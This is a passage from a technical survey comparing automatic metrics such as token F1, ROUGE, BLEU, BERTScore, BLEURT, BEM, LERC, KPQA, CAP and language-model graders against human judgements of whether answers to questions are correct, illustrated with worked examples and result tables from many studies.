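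Such cases may be uncommon, at least on SQuAD. Bulian and colleagues trained versions of BEM with and without the question as input. BEM matched the human label on 89.3% of one model's answers without the question and 90.7% with it. Adding the passage as well lowered accuracy to 89.5%. The researchers inspected 100 examples and found that only 2% or 3% required a close look at the passage. Most of the difference between BEM and token F1 must therefore come from something other than the question. The question probably matters more when models repeat it in full sentences, but people judged few such answers in this dataset.

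### Adding a detail and leaving one out

One SQuAD question asks what acquired condition results in immunodeficiency in humans. The reference is "HIV/AIDS", and a model answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". Raters accepted this answer because the extra information is useful, but its token F1 is 2/7, or 0.29. The answer "rain" gets 0.67 against the reference "infrequent rain", although it omits an essential word.

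Token F1 gives "rain" a score of 0.67 when the reference is "infrequent rain", and gives "infrequent rain" the same score when the reference is "rain", so it can't distinguish omitting a word from adding one. BERTScore's F1 can't either. BLEURT could in principle, but it was trained on ratings of translations, which should neither add nor omit anything, so it had little training signal for favouring additions.

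When Bulian and colleagues made BEM symmetric to measure how much the direction matters, its accuracy on the test set fell from 89.7% to 84.6%. The direction had a larger effect than the question did, although the two experiments used different sets of answers.

Omissions do not always lower the score. Tianxing He and colleagues cut words from the end of news summaries and found that BERTScore's F1 did not fall consistently. Recall fell, but precision rose, probably because different summaries of an article are most alike at the beginning. They recommend reporting precision and recall separately or giving recall more weight. For short answers, giving recall more weight would raise the score of the "HIV/AIDS" candidate and lower that of "rain". It would also favor a model that lists several possible answers to improve its chance of including the right one.

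### Answers unlike BLEURT's training data

A model asked for a name may reply with two words, whereas the human ratings in BLEURT's training data are of translated sentences. BLEURT may therefore be less reliable on such short texts, but this is an inference. Karpinska and colleagues excluded sentences of fewer than 15 words, and Koch and colleagues worked with news articles, so neither group tested it.

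There is some evidence that BLEURT behaves oddly on unusual input. He et al. took good translations and repeated the last four tokens of each. BLEURT's average score fell from 0.716 to 0.666 with ten repetitions, but then rose to 0.683 with 20 and 0.689 with 30, even though the text was getting worse. Very short answers are unusual in a different way, however, and BLEURT agreed with human judgement better than BERTScore did on the SQuAD equivalence pairs. If brevity does harm BLEURT, the harm is too small to cancel its other advantages over BERTScore on those pairs.

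### Missing and mistaken references

All these problems get worse when there are few references, because a candidate has fewer chances to match one. SQuAD's development set has an average of three references per question and a maximum of six. Bulian and colleagues computed scores with one reference and then with all of them. The last column is the percentage of answers that people judged correct.

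| Model | Token F1, one reference | Token F1, all | BEM, one reference | BEM, all | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

The extra references raised token F1 by about 7.5 points and BEM by about 4. With only one reference, token F1 was 9.5 points below human judgement for Luke and BEM was 3.8 points below. Comparing meaning better can therefore make up for some of the missing references, but not all. This experiment did not include BERTScore or BLEURT. Their results on SQuAD were weaker, so they may gain more than BEM from additional references.

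Sometimes a question has several correct answers with different meanings, so similarity to the reference is a poor measure of correctness. One NQ-open question asks for a city in the American Midwest. The reference is "Des Moines", and the model answered "Kansas City", which is also correct. BERTScore may give some credit because both are cities, but it would do the same for Miami, which is wrong. In other cases the reference itself is wrong. One question asks what to call a person who cannot speak. The reference is "sign language", and a model answered "mute".

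### Errors by type of metric

The table shows the usual direction of error on short answers. The entries for learned metrics refer to BERTScore and BLEURT and are based largely on tests with full sentences. Those marked "probably" are inferred from how the metrics work rather than tested directly.

| Type of answer | Overlap metrics | Learned metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong one-word name or number | Correctly 0 | Too high, especially for numbers |
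| Alias, other unit or spelled-out number | Too low | Often too low |
| Phrase with a negation added or removed | Too high | Too high |
| Two names swapped | Token F1 too high, ROUGE-L less so | Too high |
| Equivalent only in view of the question | Too low | Probably too low |
| Essential detail left out | Too high | Probably too high |
| Useful detail added | Too low | Probably too low |
| Correct answer missing from the references | Too low | Probably too low, unless similar to a reference |

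## Agreement with human judgement on full-sentence and long answers

People can word a correct sentence in many more ways than a correct name, so metrics that recognise paraphrases ought to do better on longer answers. But BLEURT has agreed with human judgement only slightly better than ROUGE on full-sentence answers, and learned metrics have no clear lead on paragraphs. A single wrong word affects the score even less in a long answer than in a short one, since getting one word in 200 wrong leaves token F1 at 0.995.

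### Full-sentence answers in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Models answer in a full sentence. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

Each question has several true reference answers and several false ones. To score a model's answer, a program finds the most similar reference of each kind and computes

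score = similarity to the closest true reference − similarity to the closest false reference.

If the score is positive, the program labels the answer true.

For the question about coughing, one true reference is "No, 'cough CPR' is ineffective for heart attacks". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered "Coughing can help stop a heart attack". Suppose the only false reference is "Coughing can stop a heart attack". The ROUGE-1 F-measure is then 2/15, or 0.13, against the true reference and 12/13, or 0.92, against the false one. The score is 0.13 − 0.92 = −0.79, so the program correctly labels the answer false.

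However, the correct answer "Coughing cannot stop a heart attack" would score 0.14 − 0.83, or −0.69, because it differs from the false reference by only one word. A true reference with similar wording would prevent this error, so the method works only if the references cover both the likely correct answers and the likely incorrect ones. The method penalizes long answers less than a fixed threshold does, because extra words lower both similarities.

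Lin and colleagues applied the method to 20 sets of answers, 19 from different combinations of model and prompt and one from a person. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched human labels for six of these sets. The judge in the last column is a version of GPT-3 that the researchers fine-tuned to label answers to these questions as true or false.

| Answers from | Label everything false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | Fine-tuned judge |
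|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 79.6 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-3, prompt encouraging truth | 41.9 | 91.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-3, prompt encouraging falsehood | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
| GPT-3, prompt for long answers | 64.3 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| UnifiedQA, largest version | 46.1 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 91.1 |
| A person | 6.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 89.5 |

BLEURT agreed with the human labels more often than ROUGE-1 on 16 of the 20 sets of answers, usually by a few percentage points. Averaged over all 20 sets, BLEURT agreed with the labels 74% of the time and ROUGE-1 72%, compared with 59% for labelling every answer false. Labelling every answer false was more accurate than both metrics on the answers to the prompt that encouraged falsehood, and narrowly more accurate than ROUGE-1 on the smallest GPT-2 model's answers.

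The judge did better than both metrics on every set, averaging 90%. Part of its lead comes from its training data, which included the reference answers and human labels for other model families' answers to the same questions. A GPT-3 model fine-tuned to decide whether two answers are equivalent averaged 73% when used in place of BLEURT, no better than BLEURT itself. This suggests that comparing answers with a fixed list of references was a bigger limitation than the measure of similarity.

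Every method did worse on longer answers. When GPT-3 answered at length, BLEURT was only about three points better than labelling everything false. The judge also did worst on these answers. According to Lin and colleagues, it did poorly on answers of several sentences and on those that mixed true and false statements. The comparison covers only one model and one prompt that produced long answers.

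Common implementations of the benchmark report BLEU and ROUGE in three forms. "Max" is the highest similarity to a true reference, "diff" is the difference in the formula above, and "acc" is the share of answers for which that difference is positive. An answer can have a high "max" and still be closer to a false reference, so "max" alone is a poor guide to truthfulness. Lin and colleagues did not compare BLEU with human labels, so their results do not support using it to judge truthfulness.

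### Correlations across tasks in BEAMetrics

Scialom and Hill compared metrics on 11 datasets, two of which contain answers to questions. One has 9,000 answers, most of them short, from the five best systems in a 2020 competition. The other has 300 answers to questions about photographs. Its published examples are full sentences, such as "The red rag is used to clean the interior of the oven".

The table gives Pearson correlations with human judgements of correctness, computed with all available references. Four datasets from other tasks show how well the metrics perform on sentences and longer texts.

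| Metric | Open questions | Photo questions | Simplified sentences | Descriptions of data | News summaries, REALSumm | News summaries, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.108 | 0.155 | 0.476 | 0.613 | 0.376 | 0.117 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.355 | 0.193 | 0.618 | 0.636 | 0.474 | 0.167 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.198 | 0.594 | 0.609 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| METEOR | 0.337 | 0.051 | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.173 |
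| BERTScore | 0.124 | 0.099 | 0.734 | 0.621 | 0.393 | 0.131 |
| BLEURT | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.799 | 0.684 | 0.341 | 0.094 |

On the open questions, ROUGE-1 did clearly better than both learned metrics. Answer length, which uses no reference, had a correlation of 0.149 with correctness, a higher correlation than BERTScore or BLEU had. BLEU may have done badly because it works poorly on answers of fewer than four tokens. On the photo questions, ROUGE and BLEURT are too close to separate with only 300 answers.

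BLEURT's largest lead was on simplified sentences. Simplifying a sentence changes its wording but keeps most of its content, much like translation, which BLEURT was trained to evaluate. Both learned metrics did worse than ROUGE-1 on the two sets of English summaries, where writers have to choose what to include. Text length therefore seems to matter less than how much two good texts can differ in content.

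Scialom and Hill offer a similar explanation. A translation has to express a given meaning, but some questions have several correct answers with different meanings, and judging them may take general knowledge that neither text contains. They found that metrics agreed less with human judgement as tasks became more open in this way, and that the drop was larger for neural metrics than for those that count words.

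### Shared topic and shared information

A long text can resemble a reference because it conveys the same information or only because it is about the same subject. Deutsch and Roth (2021) tried to separate these two causes in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*. Both ROUGE-1 and BERTScore pair words in the candidate with words in the reference, so the researchers could trace which pairs contributed to each score.

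The study used summaries of news articles from a 2008 evaluation. Experts had already marked the phrases in each summary and its references that expressed the same information. On average, word pairs within these matching phrases contributed only 25% of a summary's ROUGE-1 score and 15% of its BERTScore. The true share for ROUGE-1 may be lower, because the researchers chose the most favourable pairing wherever several were possible.

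A second analysis sorted the pairs by grammar. Words that indicate the topic, such as nouns and names, accounted for 71% of the ROUGE-1 score and 58% of BERTScore. Matches of a verb together with its subject or object, which show who did what, accounted for 2.2% and 0.9%. This method misses some information, such as the nationality in "the Turkish journalist", but Deutsch and Roth doubt that including it would change the result much.

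In their example, the reference is "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". The answer "Nadal lost to Federer" gives the same result, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" omits the winner. Each answer contains two of the reference's four words, so both have a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.5.

Across individual summaries, BERTScore and ROUGE-1 had the same Pearson correlation, 0.59, with the experts' count of shared information.

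Even so, metrics of this kind often ranked whole summarisation systems well. To find out why, Deutsch and Roth recomputed ROUGE using only noun phrases, which convey little about what happened. This version correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of systems, compared with 0.80 for ordinary ROUGE. On this data, systems that covered the right topics usually produced better summaries.

Metrics that mainly detect topic may work less well on answers to questions, because a wrong answer is usually still on topic and therefore hard for them to distinguish from a right one. Some metrics try to correct for this. KPQA, for example, gives more weight to the words that answer the question.

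Deutsch and Roth had more success with QAEval, a metric that turns each noun phrase in the reference into a question and has a model look for the answer in the summary. On average, 42% of its score came from matching information. QAEval uses token F1 to compare the short answers, so an overlap metric can be useful within a method that first isolates the facts to compare.

### Paragraph-length answers

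ROUGE was widely used for long answers, although there had been evidence against it since at least 2021. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit, but found that its answers were not based on the documents it had retrieved. They concluded that ROUGE-L is uninformative about the quality of such answers and easy to game.

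To see how gaming can work, suppose the question is why the sky is blue, and the reference answer is "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red light".

| Candidate | Right? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue because it reflects the blue of the sea | no | 0.48 |
| The sky is blue because | no answer | 0.56 |
| Short wavelengths are deflected most by molecules in the atmosphere | yes | 0.09 |

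The second candidate only rearranges the question, yet it scores highest because all five of its words occur in order in the reference. BERTScore would probably give the third candidate more credit because "wavelengths" is related to "light", but it would also reward the second for repeating the question.

Krishna and colleagues found that the usual methods of collecting human ratings for other kinds of text were unreliable for long answers. A metric's low correlation with such ratings may therefore be partly due to noise in the ratings.

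For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose the better of two answers and explain their choice. None of the existing metrics in the study predicted the experts' preferences, though some correlated with particular qualities, such as coherence. The experts also cared about how comprehensive an answer was, which a single similarity score may not reflect. Xu and colleagues recommend scoring qualities such as factuality and completeness separately.

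Later work reached similar conclusions. *LFQA-E* (2024) tested 17 metrics and examined why automatic metrics fail on long answers. It also cautions that comparing metrics without reference answers may be unfair. According to *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025), most evaluations of long answers still relied on matching strings or n-grams. For that study, people rated 2,079 of 5,236 collected answers from different language models for correctness and informativeness.

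### BLEU with strong references

The best evidence for overlap metrics on long answers comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). *BLEUBERI* used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. Strong language models wrote reference answers for 889 requests, and the researchers checked how often users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

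| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Smaller reward model | 76.7% |
| Larger reward model | 77.6% |

A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences to score answers without a reference. The larger one here has 27 billion parameters. Its agreement with human judgement is 75.6% in the paper's introduction but 77.6% in the detailed results, so BLEU with five references was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. With 889 requests, the margin of error on BLEU's figure is about three points, so it is fair to call the results similar. However, guessing would be right half the time, and choosing the longer answer was right 65% of the time, so much of BLEU's 74% would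 have been possible without comparing any words.

With one reference answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ROUGE-L and BERTScore matched users' judgements about as often as BLEU did. So in this setting, where overlap metrics do well on long answers, BERTScore's use of embeddings did little to improve agreement with users.

Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while one from the very small model did worse than choosing by length. Oliva and colleagues describe a similar effect in news summaries, where replacing the original references with ones by freelance writers raised ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness ratings.

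BLEU also tended to agree less with users when the gap in length between references and answers was larger, with a correlation of −0.78 across the models that wrote references. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues suggest that a very long reference adds so many unmatched word sequences that it obscures the difference between the two answers.

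These results are easier to reconcile with the negative studies because BLEU was only used to choose between two answers to the same request, and the researchers had removed ties. BLEU could also gain from differences in format. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with a heading for each language and the correct figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. Both scores were so low that neither would have meant much alone.

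The users were also choosing the answer they liked better, and nobody asked them to verify facts. Xu and colleagues relied on experts, who may notice errors that ordinary users miss. Some of the Chatbot Arena pairs may also have been easy, with one good answer and one poor one. Oliva and colleagues cite earlier findings that overlap metrics could identify weak systems but were poor at distinguishing medium-quality text from good text.

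BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because people can write the same expression in many ways. Each request and answer had to have at least ten words, which excluded the very short answers that cause BLEU the most trouble.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU to train models. A model wrote eight answers to each request and received higher rewards for answers with higher BLEU scores. This is a demanding test because a model in training will exploit any easy way to raise its score. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 45.9 when trained with a reward model and 35.3 with random rewards. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

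BLEU was evidently good enough to guide training without ruining the answers. But training the same model for the same number of steps to imitate the references directly gave 45.8, so much of the benefit may come from having good references. This is a problem for anyone testing the most capable models, since there may be no better model to write the references and experts are expensive.

### Legal answers from recent models

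In the Colombian law benchmark, experts wrote or reviewed the reference answers. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scored each free-text answer mainly with two language-model graders. The graders' average ratings for the models ranged from 0.309 to 0.451, while BERTScore stayed within a range of 0.018.

Even within that narrow range, BERTScore agreed with the graders to some extent. Its Spearman correlation with graded correctness across the 15 models is about 0.68, computed from the published averages. That agreement is too loose to choose a model by. Four models had the same BERTScore of 0.712, including Gemini, with a correctness score of 0.447, and Qwen2.5 72B, with 0.340. The two measures are also not fully independent, because a quarter of the correctness score is based on embeddings.

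Here too, an answer's relevance was a poor predictor of its correctness. A language-model grader rated how directly each answer addressed the question, and each model's answers averaged between 0.73 and 0.82. Across all 11,055 answers, the correlation between this rating and correctness was 0.08.

Many of the hardest questions asked for one exact fact, such as which article of a law sets the requirements for becoming a conciliator. The incorrect answer "Article 18 of Law 2220 of 2022" would have a ROUGE-1 of 0.86 against the reference, "Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022". Such errors were common. In a subset of 350 questions, a separate grader found that only 53% of the models' numbered legal citations were correct.

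A legal expert and two students checked 323 of that separate grader's decisions without seeing its scores. The grader was about half a point stricter than the three reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. Its ranking also had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the two main graders, although the correlation on individual answers was only 0.56. The reviewers did not check BERTScore, BLEU or ROUGE, so the evidence on BERTScore here is indirect.

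## Scorers trained on answer pairs or shown the question

The results so far leave open whether neural networks are poor at comparing answers or whether BERTScore and BLEURT learned the wrong thing for this task. Scorers designed for answers help to separate these explanations because they use similar networks but learn from judged answers, take the question as input, or both. They generally do much better, and most of the improvement seems to come from training on judged answers.

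### Networks trained on judged answers

BEM feeds the candidate, the reference and the question into BERT-base and returns a probability that the candidate is equivalent to the reference. Bulian and colleagues trained it on 9,090 ratings, far fewer than BLEURT had.

BEM without the question takes the same input as BERTScore, but its accuracy on XLNet's answers was about 15 points higher. Training on answer pairs therefore improved accuracy far more than including the question, which added 1.4 points.

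Adding the passage as well lowered accuracy slightly. Bulian and colleagues suggest this happened because few training examples depended on the passage, people may have rated those examples less consistently, and most of a passage is irrelevant to the answer.

BEM also worked fairly well outside SQuAD. The researchers checked 300 answers to NQ-open questions by hand and agreed with BEM on 87%. But its training answers were all phrases copied from a passage. In a small experiment with generated answers, BEM usually accepted an added detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even though the answering model might have made it up.

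LERC was trained on more varied answers. In *MOCHA*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) collected ratings from 1 to 5 for about 40,000 candidate answers from six reading tests. LERC feeds the passage, question, reference and candidate into BERT-base and predicts the rating from the first token's vector, much as BLEURT does. Before training the network on the ratings, the researchers trained it on multiple-choice tests to classify which of two answers was correct, or whether both were.

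They then trained LERC on ratings from five of the reading tests and measured its correlation with human ratings on the sixth. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over all six.

| Metric | Human labels used in training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | none | 0.450 |
| BLEU-1 | none | 0.486 |
| ROUGE-L | none | 0.503 |
| METEOR | none | 0.624 |
| BERT trained on sentence similarity | rated sentence pairs | 0.676 |
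| LERC | rated answers from other tests | 0.751 |

BERTScore came last even though it ran on the recommended RoBERTa-large, so an outdated network can't fully explain its weak results on short answers. The sentence-similarity model uses the smaller BERT-base, but it learned from human ratings and reads both answers together.

The question again made little difference. Without the multiple-choice stage, LERC had an average correlation of 0.742 on validation data when it took only the two answers, and 0.723 when it also took the question. The multiple-choice stage raised the full version to 0.755, but the researchers did not try that stage with the answers alone.

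Adding ratings from the test being scored to the training data raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.82 on MCScript, which is about everyday situations, but only from 0.85 to 0.86 on CosmosQA, which is about blog posts. LERC had no ratings from SQuAD, which was not among its six tests, and this may be one reason it fell slightly behind token F1 on the SQuAD equivalence pairs.

Chen and colleagues also wrote 200 pairs of candidates that differ in a small but important way, such as "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and "Kendall appreciates Taylor". LERC scored the better candidate higher in 80% of pairs, BERTScore in 66% and BLEU-1 in 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

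LERC still made some of the mistakes typical of general learned metrics. For a question about how old a character was when there was a bounty on his head, it gave "19" the maximum score although the reference answer was "18". The researchers had removed pairs of numbers from one of the six tests because a different number was always wrong, which may have left LERC with too few examples to learn that rule.

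#### Training on a million labelled answers

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter network on about a million combinations of question, candidate and reference. A large language model supplied the labels, and 11 people who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 97.5% of those they checked. The table shows how often each scorer matched the model's labels on four reading tests, averaged over answers from 36 models.

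| Scorer | HotpotQA | SQuAD-v2 | CoQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L on the extracted final answer | 75.6 | 72.3 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| BLEURT, large version | 29.0 | 46.5 | 23.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, prompted | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, trained on the labelled answers | 90.1 | 84.9 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, prompted | 89.6 | 81.1 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

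The two Qwen rows are the most direct evidence that training matters, because they use the same small language model. Training it on the labelled answers raised its accuracy by 15 to 22 points.

The training data included questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD-v2 but not from CoQA or DROP. On CoQA and DROP, the much larger Gemma model, which had no such training, did slightly better than BERT-as-a-Judge. The comparison also favours the trained scorers because the same language model labelled both the training and the test answers, so the scorers could learn how that model tends to label answers.

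BLEURT's figures are less informative because they show little about how well its scores rank answers. With its fixed cut-off of 0.5, it matched the labels 15% of the time on an easy multiple-choice test and 80% on a hard mathematics test, probably because it rejected nearly every answer.

When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their network without the question, its average accuracy on the four reading tests fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. On multiple-choice questions it fell by only 0.4 points, and on mathematics it did not change. The question therefore mattered more on these reading tests than it had for BEM, but much less than training did.

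### Weighting words by their importance to the question

KPQA takes the opposite approach to BEM. It uses the question but learns nothing from ratings of answers. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *KPQA*, took sentences that contain the answer to a known question and trained BERT to find the words that make up the answer. For a new question and answer, the network gives each word i a weight wᵢ, and BERTScore's recall becomes

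recall = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j) / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Precision changes in the same way, and BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L can use the weights too. For example, when asked how many steps a hypothesis test involves, a model answered seven, while the reference answer was "Four steps are involved in a hypothesis test". Human raters scored the model's answer 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L gave it 0.71 without the weights and 0.13 with them, because nearly all the weight falls on the number.

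Lee and colleagues collected ratings of 1,000 answers to MS-MARCO's search-engine questions and 1,000 answers to AVSD's questions about videos. They also used the older ratings for NarrativeQA and SemEval. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| | MS-MARCO | AVSD | NarrativeQA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 16.6 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.309 | 0.585 | 0.707 | 0.566 |
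| ROUGE-L with KPQA | 0.698 | 0.712 | 0.774 | 0.742 |
| BERTScore | 0.463 | 0.658 | 0.785 | 0.630 |
| BERTScore with KPQA | 0.673 | 0.729 | 0.782 | 0.741 |

With the weights, ROUGE-L does about as well as BERTScore on all four datasets. On the long MS-MARCO answers, weighting words by importance helped more than comparing their meanings. BERTScore gained nothing on NarrativeQA, perhaps because many of those answers consist only of key words. That explanation doesn't fit SemEval, where answers are even shorter but BERTScore gained 0.11.

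Here too, most of the gain didn't require the question. Training the weights without it gave BERTScore a correlation of 0.657 on MS-MARCO. Keeping the question but leaving MS-MARCO out of the training data lowered the correlation further, to 0.602.

In the 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, BERTScore's Spearman correlation with the SemEval ratings was 0.406, far below ROUGE-L's. Lee and colleagues used BERTScore with rarity weights and report 0.602, slightly above ROUGE-L's 0.580. The earlier poor result may therefore have been partly due to BERTScore's settings.

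KPQA can also weight the wrong words. Of the 100 answers on which weighted BERTScore differed most from human judgments, 51 answered questions about numbers. In some of them, a unit such as "million" or "years" had too much weight.

### Explicit rules in a small classifier

*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts seven of the rules that trivia competitions use to accept answers consistently. Under these rules, a well-known alias is acceptable, so "Joseph Biden" is correct when the reference is "Joe Biden". A date has to be exact unless the question asks for an approximation, so "2021" is wrong when the reference is "Jan 20, 2021". Token F1 gives both answers 0.5.

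PEDANTS first estimates which rule applies and what type of question it is, such as "who" or "when". A logistic regression then combines these estimates with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves. It adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. The training data were BEM's examples and 3,989 more that GPT-4 wrote from a few handmade ones.

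Across several datasets, PEDANTS matched human judgments about as consistently as GPT-4 and a RoBERTa version of BEM did. It did better than the RoBERTa version on short factual answers but worse on longer ones. Its vocabulary is small, so it can fail to match "cold" with "chilly" or even "apple" with "apples".

Li and colleagues also found that BERTScore and the RoBERTa scorer gave high scores to pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right". Training on answers evidently reduces this kind of error but does not eliminate it.

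### Testing whether one answer implies the other

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, introduced a scorer called CAP, which also uses the question but doesn't learn from ratings of answers. One network combines the question with the reference to make a statement, g, and combines it with the candidate to make another, p. A second network estimates the probability that one statement implies the other, contradicts it or does neither (the neutral case). The score for one direction is

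D(g → p) = P(implies) + 0.3 · P(neutral),

and the final score is

CAP = 0.85 · D(g → p) + 0.15 · D(p → g).

The researchers defined eight classes of answer to test CAP. The examples here are invented and use the request "Name three cities in Europe" with the reference answer "Paris, Rome and Madrid".

| Class, from best to worst | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Madrid |
| Equivalent | Madrid, Rome and the French capital |
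| Alternative correct | Oslo, Vienna and Prague |
| Correct with true additions | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals |
| Partial | Paris and Rome |
| Correct with false additions | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Tokyo |
| Invalid | Tokyo, Lima and Cairo |
| Contradictory | Paris, Rome and Madrid are not in Europe |

The first three classes share the top rank. The test set has 7,827 answers to questions taken from school and university multiple-choice tests, with the options removed. A language model wrote the answers when prompted for one class at a time. People relabelled 1,638 of the 8,827 answers in the full set, and their labels mostly matched the intended classes.

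The first column of results shows how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer from the better class. The other columns cover harder comparisons. COMET is a translation metric trained, like BLEURT, on human ratings.

| Metric | All pairs | Equivalent above partial | True additions above partial | True additions above false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 51.6% | 36.5% | 51.4% | 34.8% |
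| ROUGE-L | 55.4% | 23.2% | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| BERTScore | 56.2% | 51.9% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| COMET | 61.1% | 47.4% | 26.9% | 41.6% |
| CAP | 77.7% | 59.7% | 16.3% | 69.5% |

CAP's 16.3% follows from its formula. A complete reference implies a partial answer, but the partial answer does not imply the reference. If the network is certain about both directions, the partial answer scores 0.85 · 1 + 0.15 · 0.3 = 0.895. An answer that adds a true detail implies the reference, but the reference does not imply the detail, so the answer scores 0.85 · 0.3 + 0.15 · 1 = 0.405.

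Yotkova and colleagues chose the order of the classes themselves, then picked the weights 0.85 and 0.3 partly because they reproduced that order best on 1,000 separate answers, so the overall result is not a fully independent test of CAP. Someone who considers extra detail worse than omissions might reverse two of the classes. The comparison also left out BEM, LERC and language-model graders, so it shows only that CAP does better than general metrics on this ordering.

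Correct answers that differ from the reference are another problem for CAP. "Mars" and "Jupiter" may both be acceptable, but neither implies the other. For each of three models, people classified answers to 1,000 of the questions, and 235 of GPT-4o's answers were correct alternatives. Their average CAP score was 0.32, only slightly above the 0.26 for the model's invalid answers.

### Language-model graders

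Many recent studies of short factual answers use a general language model as the grader. The prompt usually contains the question, the reference, the candidate and instructions. In a common template, which *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, the grader must choose "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The template includes worked examples of each, such as answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children.

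Grading prompts differ in which answers they accept. The prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has the grader accept reasonable synonyms and focus on the content of the final answer. The prompt in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also accepts some vague but correct answers and occasionally lets the grader's own knowledge override the reference.

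Agreement with people is usually high. It was 98.0% on single-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, where one person labelled 50 answers from each model, and about 92% on short answers in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. It was lower in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, where GPT-4o-mini and a person agreed 84% of the time on whether a model had attempted an answer.

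Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each side assigned labels at random while keeping its own proportion of each label. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, which gives a kappa of about 0.74. The grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. GPT-4o's accuracy would therefore be 62% by the grader's labels, compared with 72% by people's. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the reference but less specific.

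The choice of examples also affects the result. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.936 after dropping the answers on which its two annotators disagreed, which were probably among the hardest to grade.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested two graders on riddles from many cultures, which often have more than one good solution. Kappa was between 0.79 and 0.84, close to the agreement between people. However, each grader rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of other correct answers. The graders shared about two thirds of their errors, so combining their verdicts would leave many errors in place.

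#### When the grader overrides the reference

A grader may rely on what it learned in training even when the prompt supplies a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the reference with an unrelated answer of the same type. For example, for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced "Shere Khan" with the actor "Bing Russell". The graders' task was to compare the candidate with whichever reference they received.

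The table shows the percentage of right verdicts on 1,000 NQ-open questions, using this example to stand for all of them.

| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | 98.5 | 88.1 | 97.1 |
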